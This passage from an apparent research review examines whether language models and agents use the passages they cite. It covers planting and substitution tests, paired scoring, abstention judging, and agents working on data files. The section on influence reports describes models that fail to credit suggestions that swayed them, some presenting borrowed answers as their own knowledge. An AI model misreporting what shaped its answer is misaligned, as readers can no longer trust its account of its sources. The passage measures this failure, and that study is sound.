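|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed date | 0.79 |
| How the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
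| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 |

Removing passages worked poorly partly because other passages may state the same fact. Removing a passage also doesn't force the model to choose between two dates, as substituting a different date does.

A more basic limitation of the best methods is that the detector mostly measured whether the model already knew the date. The model's confidence in the date before it received any passages was about as informative as the change in its confidence once it had them. Its confidence with the passages present was almost useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 for five of the six models.

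A model can know an answer without using that knowledge. The closed-book baseline showed that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered passages even when it could produce the original date unaided. A detector that attributed the model's answer to memory whenever it could produce the original date unaided would be wrong in 87% of those cases. Within this group, the best detector's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

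To decide whether such flags are worth showing to readers, let p be the share of flags that are correct, and let c be the harm of missing an answer from memory, relative to the harm of a needless flag. A correct flag saves c and a wrong one costs 1, so flagging is worthwhile when pc > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be correct for flagging to reduce the total harm. No model reached that level, and the best, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 45%. If missing an answer from memory is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 25%. Flagging then reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for the others and not at all for three of them.

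In practice, the detector would do worse, because it would have to check every number in an answer rather than one identified in advance. Checking every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers lowered its AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668.

### Passages that shaped the answer but went uncited

A model can also use a passage without citing it. Cai and Cai (2026) used a value swap to look for both errors in 418 cited answers that Qwen3-8B gave to HotpotQA questions. Their paper, *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, is mainly about what a model retains after a source disappears from its working memory.

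The test was to change a value in a passage and measure the resulting change in the log-odds between the correct value and a decoy. A passage is considered load-bearing if changing it has a large enough effect. Swapping the value in the passage that contained the answer moved the log-odds by 36.1 on average, while changing a placebo passage moved them by 0.04. In another control, swapping a planted value that the model could only have gotten from the passage moved the log-odds by 40.7.

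Only 1.5% of the citations were decorative, meaning that the cited passage was not load-bearing. The model made the reverse error much more often, failing to cite 20.7% of the load-bearing passages even though changing them moved the log-odds by an average of 30.7.

Most of these omissions were bridge passages, which connect the subject of the question to the passage with the answer. Suppose the question asks when the designer of the Orsley footbridge was born. One passage says that Edith Marlow designed the footbridge, and another says that she was born in 1922. The first passage is needed to identify her, but a model may cite only the second. The model's answer depended on a bridge passage for 76% of the questions, but the model cited the bridge passage for only 30%.

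Whether this is an error depends on what a citation should cover. The bridge passage does not contain the year, so on its own it does not meet Wallat and colleagues' support requirement, but a reader cannot verify the answer without it. A citation policy for questions with several steps should therefore require every passage in the chain.

Cai and Cai argue that an entailment check cannot detect the omission, because the bridge passage does not entail the answer. Whether it can depends on how the answer is worded. "She was born in 1922" follows from the passage about her birth, if it is clear who "she" is. "The designer of the Orsley footbridge was born in 1922" follows only from both passages together, so checking that sentence against all its citations could detect the missing one.

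These rates come from one model and short searches, typically with two search steps and about four passages. Cai and Cai's test may also count a passage as used when Abbas and colleagues' test would label the answer as coming from memory, because a swap can make the correct value much less likely without changing the answer the model would write.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The published rates range from about 1% to 57%, but they are percentages of different things.

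| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting, Wallat and colleagues | Adds words from the answer to another passage | Citations that move, among answers that repeat the words | 12–57% |
| Planting, Khan and Bhuyan | Adds four words to a relevant but uncited passage | Citations that move, among all cited sentences tested | 2.9–14.8% |
| Substitution, Abbas and colleagues | Replaces a value in every passage | Answers that keep the old value, among those the test can decide | 1.2–15.7% |
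| Value swap, Cai and Cai | Changes a value in a passage | Passages with too little effect, among cited passages | 1.5% |
| Value swap, Cai and Cai | Changes a value in a passage | Uncited passages, among load-bearing passages | 20.7% |

One rate cannot be converted into another. A model that always took its answers from the passages but chose citations by matching words would do badly on the planting test and perfectly on value substitution. A model that always answered familiar questions from memory and then cited the most relevant passage could do the reverse.

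The 57% on Command R+ comes from passages chosen to be tempting, so it does not estimate how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in relevant passages but found much lower rates. They used a different model, prompt and scoring rule, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Masking the regions that a video model cites

The same question arises for models that cite parts of a video. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to explain their answers step by step, citing a time span and a rectangular box for each step. They then blacked out the cited boxes and asked again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames. The measure is

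cite gap = share of correct answers lost with cited boxes masked − share lost with random boxes masked

They used CLEVRER, which has simulated scenes of colliding objects, and NExT-QA, which has real videos. The results below for cited boxes pool five models for each set of questions.

| Questions and test | Correct answers lost, cited material masked | Correct answers lost, random boxes masked |
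|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA, named objects or people in every frame (two models) | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, masking the cited boxes hurt performance about twice as much as masking random ones. On NExT-QA, it made almost no difference, although most of the cited boxes seemed to be in the right place. According to an object detector, 60% to 62% of them matched the person or object the model named, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes. Checking the boxes' positions would not have revealed how little the answers depended on the boxes.

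The gap is small partly because many NExT-QA answers did not depend on the video. Blacking out every frame changed only 29% of correct answers, compared with 48% on CLEVRER. But the gap was still small among the NExT-QA answers that did change, at 4.5% for cited boxes and 3.9% for random ones.

Another reason is repetition, since the people and objects the models named were visible in about 14 of the 16 frames and a citation covered only two. Masking them in every frame changed far more answers than masking the cited boxes did. A model may therefore have used the cited region but found the same information elsewhere when that region was masked. The models' new explanations are consistent with this, since they cited a different box in the same frame in 67% to 74% of steps.

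A positive gap shows that the citations point to something the answer depends on, but not that the model reached its answer through the explanation it wrote. On CLEVRER, models trained without step-by-step explanations also depended on the relevant objects.

### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss studied the internal process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by copying activations between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document. They measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. If D is that preference, the effect of copying an activation into the irrelevant run is

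score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

A score of 1 means that the copy fully restored the tendency to cite.

The decision depended on several components. The name matching described above happened early in the network, components in the middle layers passed on the result, and later ones turned it into a preference for the bracket. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single component usually brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

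Strengthening or weakening these components also changed how often the model cited documents. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a smaller set by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. But across the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more citations to both relevant and irrelevant documents, so the adjustment partly controls how often the model cites in general, regardless of relevance.

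This could help explain why planted words attract citations, since both results involve matching text. But the evidence is indirect, because the Llama experiment concerned names shared by the question and document, while Khan and Bhuyan planted words from the answer and used a different model.

It also remains uncertain how separate citing is from answering. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not compare the two processes. When they strengthened the citation components on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests that some components affect both. The share of citations that named exactly the right documents also rose, from 0.1% to 2.4%.

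### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers can train a model to report what influenced its answer, so they don't have to infer this from its citations. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on, or "none". The information could be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.

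They checked each report by removing the information and asking the question four more times. They classed the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer the information pointed to, but gave that answer at most once in the four new runs. They classed it as non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or gave it at least three times without the information. They left out the remaining cases, where the model gave that answer in two of the new runs, as unclear.

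The score is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model credits influential information and how often it leaves out non-influential information. Guessing at random, always giving credit and never giving credit all score 0.50.

Eleven frontier models scored only 0.50 to 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them each credited at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, so its reports were nearly uninformative. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones.

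The researchers' training method, CREDIT, trains a model on corrected versions of its own responses. The correction keeps the reasoning and the answer but replaces the final line with one that matches the result of the removal test. The table shows the results for user suggestions on a smaller test set.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Influential suggestions not credited, after | Non-influential suggestions credited, after |
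|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would already score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer on their own. This rule does no better than chance on the harder test, which uses only answers that match the suggestion. The three models with published results on that test scored 0.74 to 0.82 after training, up from 0.49 to 0.68, so they had learned something about whether an answer depended on the suggestion, beyond whether it matched.

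The training had to target the text that users read. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer. Training on the correct format with shuffled labels also produced a score of 0.50, so learning to write the extra line was not enough.

The skill transferred only partly to kinds of information that were not in the training data. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer appeared in the question's metadata, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 when it appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Training on user suggestions alone taught the model to credit either the user or no source at all, and its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

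In grounded question answering, a model that already knows the capital of Germany would answer "Berlin" without document 1. Under this definition of influence, the document therefore counts as non-influential, and crediting it counts as an error. But a citation to a passage that confirms the answer still helps the reader. A system could provide citations for checking the answer and separately state whether the answer depended on the documents.

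Such a line would still need occasional checks. The trained Qwen3-8B was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases (16%) across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases where it failed to credit information that had influenced its answer, and in 32 of them the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Repeating the question without the information is a more reliable test, but it requires extra runs for every source.

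## Scoring matched conditions and judging the uncertainty

Suppose a test asks 100 questions twice, once with the evidence and once without it. A model that reads perfectly but never abstains gets everything right with the evidence and everything wrong without it, so it scores 50%. A model that always abstains also scores 50%. If a question counts only when both responses are right, both models score zero, as they should, since neither changes its behaviour when the evidence is removed.

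*Lost in Contrast* (2026) combines accuracy and abstention in a score called decision utility, the share of inputs on which the model answers correctly or abstains correctly. On an evenly balanced test, both of these models still score 50%.

If s is the success rate with the evidence and w the success rate without it, the share of pairs with both responses right can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, s + w − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(s, w)

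When s and w are both 50%, the pair score can be anything from 0% to 50%. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) show how much this matters in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, where they asked questions about road scenes with and without the camera images needed to answer them.

| Model | Right with evidence | Abstained without | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
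| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |

If Qwen's successes in the two conditions were unrelated, it would get about 27% of the pairs right (0.548 × 0.493). Its score is lower, so it tended to succeed in one condition on the questions it failed in the other. This happens when a model always answers some kinds of question and always abstains on others. On questions about whether something was moving, for example, Qwen was right 83.2% of the time with the evidence but got only 1.1% of the pairs right.

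### EviScope: four responses to each question

Deswal's EviScope applies the same idea to 40 questions from SQuAD, each in four versions, with at most three questions from any one article. Two annotators worked out the correct response to all 160 versions without seeing the labels, and they disagreed on only one. They agreed less often (74.4%) on whether answers and citations were valid, mainly because they filled in the conflict cases differently. Deswal therefore left those judgements out of the scores.

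For question i, let Sᵢ, Nᵢ, Iᵢ and Cᵢ equal 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails with, in order, the supporting passage alone, that passage among irrelevant ones, the irrelevant ones alone, and the supporting passage with a contradiction. Success means a correct answer that cites the supporting passage in the first two conditions, an abstention in the third and a report of the conflict in the fourth. With n questions, the paired scores are

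evidence removal sensitivity = (1/n) Σ SᵢIᵢ

noise robustness = (1/n) Σ SᵢNᵢ

conflict sensitivity = (1/n) Σ SᵢCᵢ

quartet consistency = (1/n) Σ SᵢNᵢIᵢCᵢ

The table gives these scores for three models under Deswal's plain prompt and the prompt that asked them to check the evidence first. Answer accuracy covers only the two conditions that have an answer, and "all responses" is the ordinary average over all four conditions.

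| Model and prompt | Answer accuracy | All responses | Removal | Noise | Conflict | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, evidence check | 0.738 | 0.644 | 0.150 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evidence check | 0.850 | 0.706 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.100 |
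| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, evidence check | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The evidence check left Qwen's answer accuracy unchanged at 0.738 but reduced the number of questions it handled correctly in all four conditions from 20 to 6. Nearly all of this drop came from the condition without support, where Qwen mostly reported conflicts that did not exist instead of abstaining. These errors did not affect answer accuracy, which excludes that condition. They would also have had little effect on a score that counted both abstentions and conflict reports as not answering.

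The evidence check raised Llama's answer accuracy from 0.700 to 0.850 but lowered its consistency from 0.375 to 0.100, because Llama then answered most of the versions that contained a contradiction. A developer who chose a prompt by answer accuracy would choose the evidence check, which hides disagreements between documents.

Quartet consistency is hard to do well on. A model that succeeded 85% of the time in each condition, independently, would get all four right only 52% of the time. Reports should therefore give quartet consistency alongside the two-way scores, which show where the failures are. It is not directly comparable with a pair score from another test.

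### Testing whether the difference is luck

The published scores imply the following results for Qwen's 40 questions.

| | Evidence check: all four right | Evidence check: not all right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: all four right | 5 | 15 |
| Plain prompt: not all right | 1 | 19 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 discordant questions, those on which the prompts gave different results. The other 24 favour neither prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1, in either direction, is

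p = 2 × (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶ = 34 / 65,536 = 0.00052

The 1 is the number of ways all 16 questions could favour the same prompt, and the 16 is the number of ways exactly one could favour the other. For Llama, the split was 13 to 2 in favour of the plain prompt, which gives p = 0.0074. Both results remain significant after a correction for testing three models, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.017. For Gemini, the prompts gave different results on only one question, so p = 1.

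Gemini's result does not show that the prompts work equally well. With fewer than six discordant questions, p cannot fall below 0.05 even if they all favour the same prompt, and six out of 40 is a gap of 15 points. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for testing fairness, calculates how uneven the split must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With 15 discordant pairs, the split must be about 84% to 16%, which on 40 questions is a difference of about 25 points. The protocol also requires every report of "no evidence of an effect" to state the smallest effect the test could have detected, a rule that would also suit experiments on evidence use.

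The individual rates are uncertain too. If a model abstains on all 40 unsupported versions, the exact 95% interval for its true failure rate still extends up to 8.8%. Gemini answered 2 of the 40 contradictory versions, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 17%.

Some limits would remain even with more questions of the same kind. The versions without support contained only unrelated passages, which made the lack of evidence easy to notice. The contradictory documents gave no dates or signs of authority that might justify preferring one. Deswal also tried only one wording of the evidence check, so the results show that this wording harmed two small models, not that explicit checks do harm in general.

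### Coverage, abstention and unsafe answers

Quartet consistency treats every failure alike, but some failures are worse than others. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, uses separate measures for answering and abstaining. If a model receives n inputs, answers A of them and gets A_c of those answers right, then

coverage = A / n

false-abstention rate = 1 − A / n, when the evidence is present

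abstention recall = 1 − A / n, when the evidence is absent

unsafe-answer rate = (A − A_c) / n, when the evidence is absent

Andrew applied them to 1,000 artificial clinical notes. For each note, a model had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, came after or overlapped with the start of treatment, or abstain. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B answered 700 of the original notes, so its coverage was 70.0% and its false-abstention rate 30.0%. It got 66.3% of those answers right.

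A program then masked the evidence by replacing a phrase such as "prior to" with a visible marker. Mistral answered 331 of the 1,000 masked notes (33.1%) and abstained on the other 66.9%. It got 160 of the 331 right (48.3%). The other 171 answers were wrong, so the unsafe-answer rate was 17.1% of all 1,000 notes.

That rate counts only wrong answers as failures, although every masked note is labeled as having no available answer. If correct answers also count as failures, the rate rises from 17.1% to 33.1%. A model guessing at random among the three possible relations would be right about a third of the time, so counting only wrong answers understates the failure rate of any model that guesses.

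The average also combines two different groups. The program found a phrase to mask in only 421 notes. It left the other 579 intact and added a notice that the necessary timing cue had been omitted. Mistral abstained on all 579, so all 331 answers came from the 421 masked notes. The table separates the two groups and adds a later test, in which Mistral rewrote notes to delete the timing without indicating the deletion. BioClinicalBERT is a much smaller model that Andrew had trained to abstain on notes with the markers and notices.

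| Model and notes | Answered | Right, among answers | Failures if only wrong answers count | Failures if any answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, phrase masked (421) | 78.6% | 48.3% | 40.6% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, notice added (579) | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, timing silently deleted (238) | 27.7% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 27.7% |
| BioClinicalBERT, timing silently deleted (37) | 100% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 100% |

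BioClinicalBERT answered every one of the silently edited notes, so its failure rate there is 100% if any answer counts as a failure. Counting only wrong answers as failures makes it look about as safe on those notes as Mistral on the notes with a masked phrase. BioClinicalBERT had abstained on 99% of the notes with markers or notices, so it had apparently learned to recognise those signs rather than the missing evidence.

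Counting every answer as a failure is right only if the evidence is absent, which is doubtful here. The masked notes may have kept other wording about the timing. The notes with an added notice still contained all their original text, and before the notice was added, BioClinicalBERT had correctly classified 84.3% of those it was tested on. For the silently edited notes, Andrew kept only rewrites from which Mistral, acting as a judge, could not recover the relation. This makes it more likely that the evidence is absent, but it also favours Mistral in the results because it selected notes that Mistral found hard to answer.

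Abstention recall needs to be compared with the abstention rate on the same items before the change, just as the planting test needed a run with nothing planted. Mistral abstained on 21.4% of the notes with a masked phrase, but it had abstained on 14.7% of those notes when they were intact. Masking the phrase raised abstention by only 6.7 points, while accuracy on the answers Mistral gave fell from 78.0% to 48.3%.

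The choice of rule matters more when the model can often be right without evidence. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports correct answers from memory in a separate column. On two sets of questions that the retrieved passages could not answer, the search agent Search-R1 never abstained and was right from memory only 5.1% and 3.0% of the time. Its failure rate is therefore close to 100% under either rule.

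### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Deswal's models had to choose from a fixed list of actions, so a program could score them without interpretation. Free text is harder. Rules based on key phrases miss unusual wording, and models that act as judges tend to see abstentions where people do not:

| Work | Responses checked | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | 200 | 4 disagreements, all cases where only the judge saw an abstention |
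| *Over-Searching* | 100 | 16 disagreements, 10 of them in that direction |
| *Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 100 | 16 disagreements, 13 of them in that direction |

*AgentAbstain* (2026) did best, after its researchers revised the judge's instructions several times and described what counts as abstention in each kind of case. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* checked its judge on 100 responses, all from GPT-4o-mini, so the check cannot show whether the judge systematically favours any model. The paper still calls the judge's bias acceptable on the grounds that it does not.

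*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used key phrases and a model judge to detect abstentions, then examined the detector's mistakes. Some mislabelled responses discussed missing information at length but ended with a definite answer. Others answered "No" or "Neither", which the judge classified as refusals. That mistake would be serious in a test where a record of absence makes "no" the correct answer. The detector labelled 13 of 67 real answers as abstentions, so at that error rate a model that never abstained would appear to do so 19% of the time. This bias raises a model's score when evidence is absent and lowers it when evidence is present.

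Checking a judge against human labels requires examples of both abstention and non-abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) chose its judge using 300 labelled responses, sampled to include some that a preliminary judge had called abstentions and some that it had not. The labels also distinguished full from partial abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* used a second judge so that no model was the only judge of its own responses, and the two agreed on 94.4% of the responses that both labelled. The paper also rescored all responses by matching text. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron's estimated loss in accuracy was 32.9 points using the judge and 30.8 using text matching, so the conclusion did not depend on the scoring method.

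Some responses fit no category, and discarding them can change a result considerably. In the value-substitution test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's 8.2% rate of answering from memory excludes roughly a fifth of the cases as undecided. The rate would be about 27% if all of those had come from memory and about 7% if none had. Reporting both extremes shows how much depends on the missing cases. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* instead keeps failed and unreadable responses in the total. Some of these result from the parser, which rejected the answer line in 23 of Nemotron's responses in the search experiments because it was in bold type.

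### Resampling whole questions

EviScope's 160 responses per model and prompt are not independent, because a question that is unusually easy is likely to be easy in all four versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem among paraphrases by resampling whole questions. For EviScope, this would mean drawing 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score from all the responses to each question drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the reported range would be the one that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

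Questions about the same passage are also related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns about this for SQuAD and similar reading tests. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, another such test. When questions share a passage or article, that is the right unit to resample.

The size of the problem depends on the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

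where m is the average number of items in a group and r is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of items by D gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With four questions per passage and r = 0.3, D is 1.9, so 400 questions are worth about 210. Andrew's study contains the extreme case. One of its conditions replaced all 1,000 notes with the same short text, which stated that the timing was not documented. Mistral abstained 1,000 times, but this is really one observation.

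### Repeating the same question

A model can also give different answers to an identical input. If V is the variation between questions and W the average variation between repeated answers to one question, then with K answers to each of n questions the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

Asking each question repeatedly reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that W usually matters more than V when two models answer the same questions. On a set of 164 coding problems, averaging repeated answers lowered the difference needed for statistical significance from about 8 points to between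 2 and 4. Those results come mainly from coding and mathematics, and answers may vary less in grounded question answering because the text often contains the answer.

Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choice, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers across runs. Andrew ran Mistral twice at temperature zero with the same settings, and it answered 700 of the original notes in one run and 694 in the other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

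Collecting only one answer per question is a particular problem when researchers keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky, so accuracy would drop on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* collected one answer per condition at a temperature of 0.7, but its main comparison avoided this problem by using every eligible question and counting changes in both directions. When the conversation contained a confident wrong answer, Nemotron went from right to wrong on 102 questions and from wrong to right on 18, a net loss of 16.1 points over 523 questions. Asking each question twice under the same condition would show how many of those 120 reversals to expect from chance.

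If the model answers each question several times in each condition, the pair score for a question becomes a fraction, which is the chance that two responses, one drawn from each condition, are both right. The McNemar test needs a success or failure for each question, so resampling whole questions is a better way to estimate the uncertainty in these scores.

### How many questions a test needs

Let d be the share of questions on which two conditions, or two models, give different results, and δ the difference in their success rates. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to model rankings, comes to

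n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The two prompts gave different results on 40% of Qwen's questions. At that level of disagreement, a test needs about 310 questions to detect a difference of 10 points and 1,250 to detect one of 5 points. If the conditions disagree on only 10% of questions, 310 are enough for 5 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about its own results, where a gain of 3.0 points in a comparison with few disagreements was more informative than one of 3.5 points in a comparison with many.

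These figures are minimums. In Kotawala's simulations, the exact McNemar test detects a difference about 76% of the time when the formula gives 80%. Related questions multiply the number needed by the design effect, and a strict correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles it. The value of d must also be estimated, usually from a pilot. A pilot the size of EviScope gives only a rough estimate, since 16 disagreements in 40 are compatible with a true share from 25% to 57%. At the upper end of that range, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 440 questions.

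## Applying the tests to agents that analyse data and use tools

In most of the tests so far, the experimenter put the evidence in the model's input. An agent, which is a language model that repeatedly runs code or calls tools and reads the results, has to find the evidence itself. If it never opens the file that contains the evidence, editing that file cannot change its answer. It may also find things the experimenter did not mean to supply, such as an old file name. The standard for abstention also changes, because an agent can often get evidence it lacks and should then look before abstaining.

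### Evidence that the agent never opens

Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, gave agents one tool that searched for passages and returned short snippets, and another that opened a passage in full. At minimal reasoning effort, gpt-5-mini often answered without opening a passage. They then added a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one. The rule raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.4% on 617 MuSiQue questions that the model had originally answered without opening a passage. Those original answers may still have used some evidence, since a snippet can contain the answer.

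An agent can also read the wrong file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) asked agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a geochemistry simulator. When the simulator saved its report as a file and gave the agent only a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 opened no part of the report in 42% to 60% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in about 10%. The GPT models mostly read a second file, which they had told the simulator to write and which gave the same values to more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

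Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 how to round did not help. Telling the models to answer from the report reduced skipping to below 2%, and they then chose the correct value about 99% of the time when they saw it. If an experimenter testing value substitution edited only the report, these agents would return the old value, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that they had answered from memory. The experimenter therefore has to edit every output that contains the value.

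### Data with the evidence intact, withdrawn or reversed

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* applies matched conditions to single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The researchers made three edited versions of the data file.

| Version | Change | Answer the data support |
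|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Null | Cells and genes reordered, cell and donor labels renamed | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Flip | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 |

The null version is a placebo edit, and the flip replaces one value with another. For other questions, the researchers withdrew the evidence by removing a comparison group or making the candidate groups equally common.

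Before running the agents, they chose a statistic that would settle each question. For the tendon question, it was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. To verify the versions, they recalculated the statistic on every edited file, including the raw counts, and accepted a version only if the result changed or stayed the same as intended. The method therefore works only for questions that one statistic can settle, which were 22 of the 193 in BAISBench, the benchmark they used. They dropped four of the 22 because the original data did not support the official answer.

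Data files can leak in more places than passages, where titles were the main problem. The agent that recovered a swap during development used a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. The single-cell files also contained summaries calculated before the edits. The researchers therefore passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed the summaries and wrote standard headers, so the format could not reveal which files they had edited.

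They tested five models on 18 questions, three times each, and ran Biomni, a biomedical agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, once.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit for original answer after withdrawal | Followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% |
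| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% |
| Biomni | 100% | – | 72% | 67% |

The three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, so the data added only 12 percentage points. As with the outcome-only agent in MedAgent-R1, high accuracy did not mean that the answers depended on what the agent had found. Null edits changed the Claude models' answers no more often than running the same version twice did (98% agreement in both cases), so the larger changes after withdrawals and flips were not random variation.

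After evidence was withdrawn, the Claude models reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it because it was the only option left. The test partly encouraged this by requiring agents to pick one of four options. Agents could still choose by elimination, so the withdrawn versions are not strict cases of absent evidence.

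When given the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data, 6% on flipped data and none on intact data. Adding the option cut credit for the original answer after a withdrawal from 77% to 31% and did not reduce accuracy on intact data. Much of the apparent failure to abstain came from the answer format, but the models still did not abstain in 43% of runs on withdrawn data.

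The Claude models followed 61% of flips and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping it can be reasonable if the data look wrong. When the researchers moved the activity of a well-known rod-cell gene to cone cells, Sonnet 5 wrote that the gene seemed mislabelled and that it was answering from known biology. But in most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they didn't mention a conflict, and they followed only 67% of flips that looked biologically ordinary.

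To test the role of prior knowledge, the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless identifiers in the data and the text of ten questions. The table gives the Claude models' results.

| Measure | Real gene names | Meaningless identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Credit for original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |

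The models followed nearly all the flips once they no longer recognised the genes, so they could evidently do the analysis, and their knowledge of the genes is the most likely reason they had resisted before. However, knowing an answer did not by itself predict resistance. In the main experiment, the models followed 62% of flips when they had answered correctly without data and 57% when they had not. The experiment with hidden names can't show whether the models had ignored the data or looked at them and rejected them, because hiding the names also removes any reason to find the flipped data implausible.

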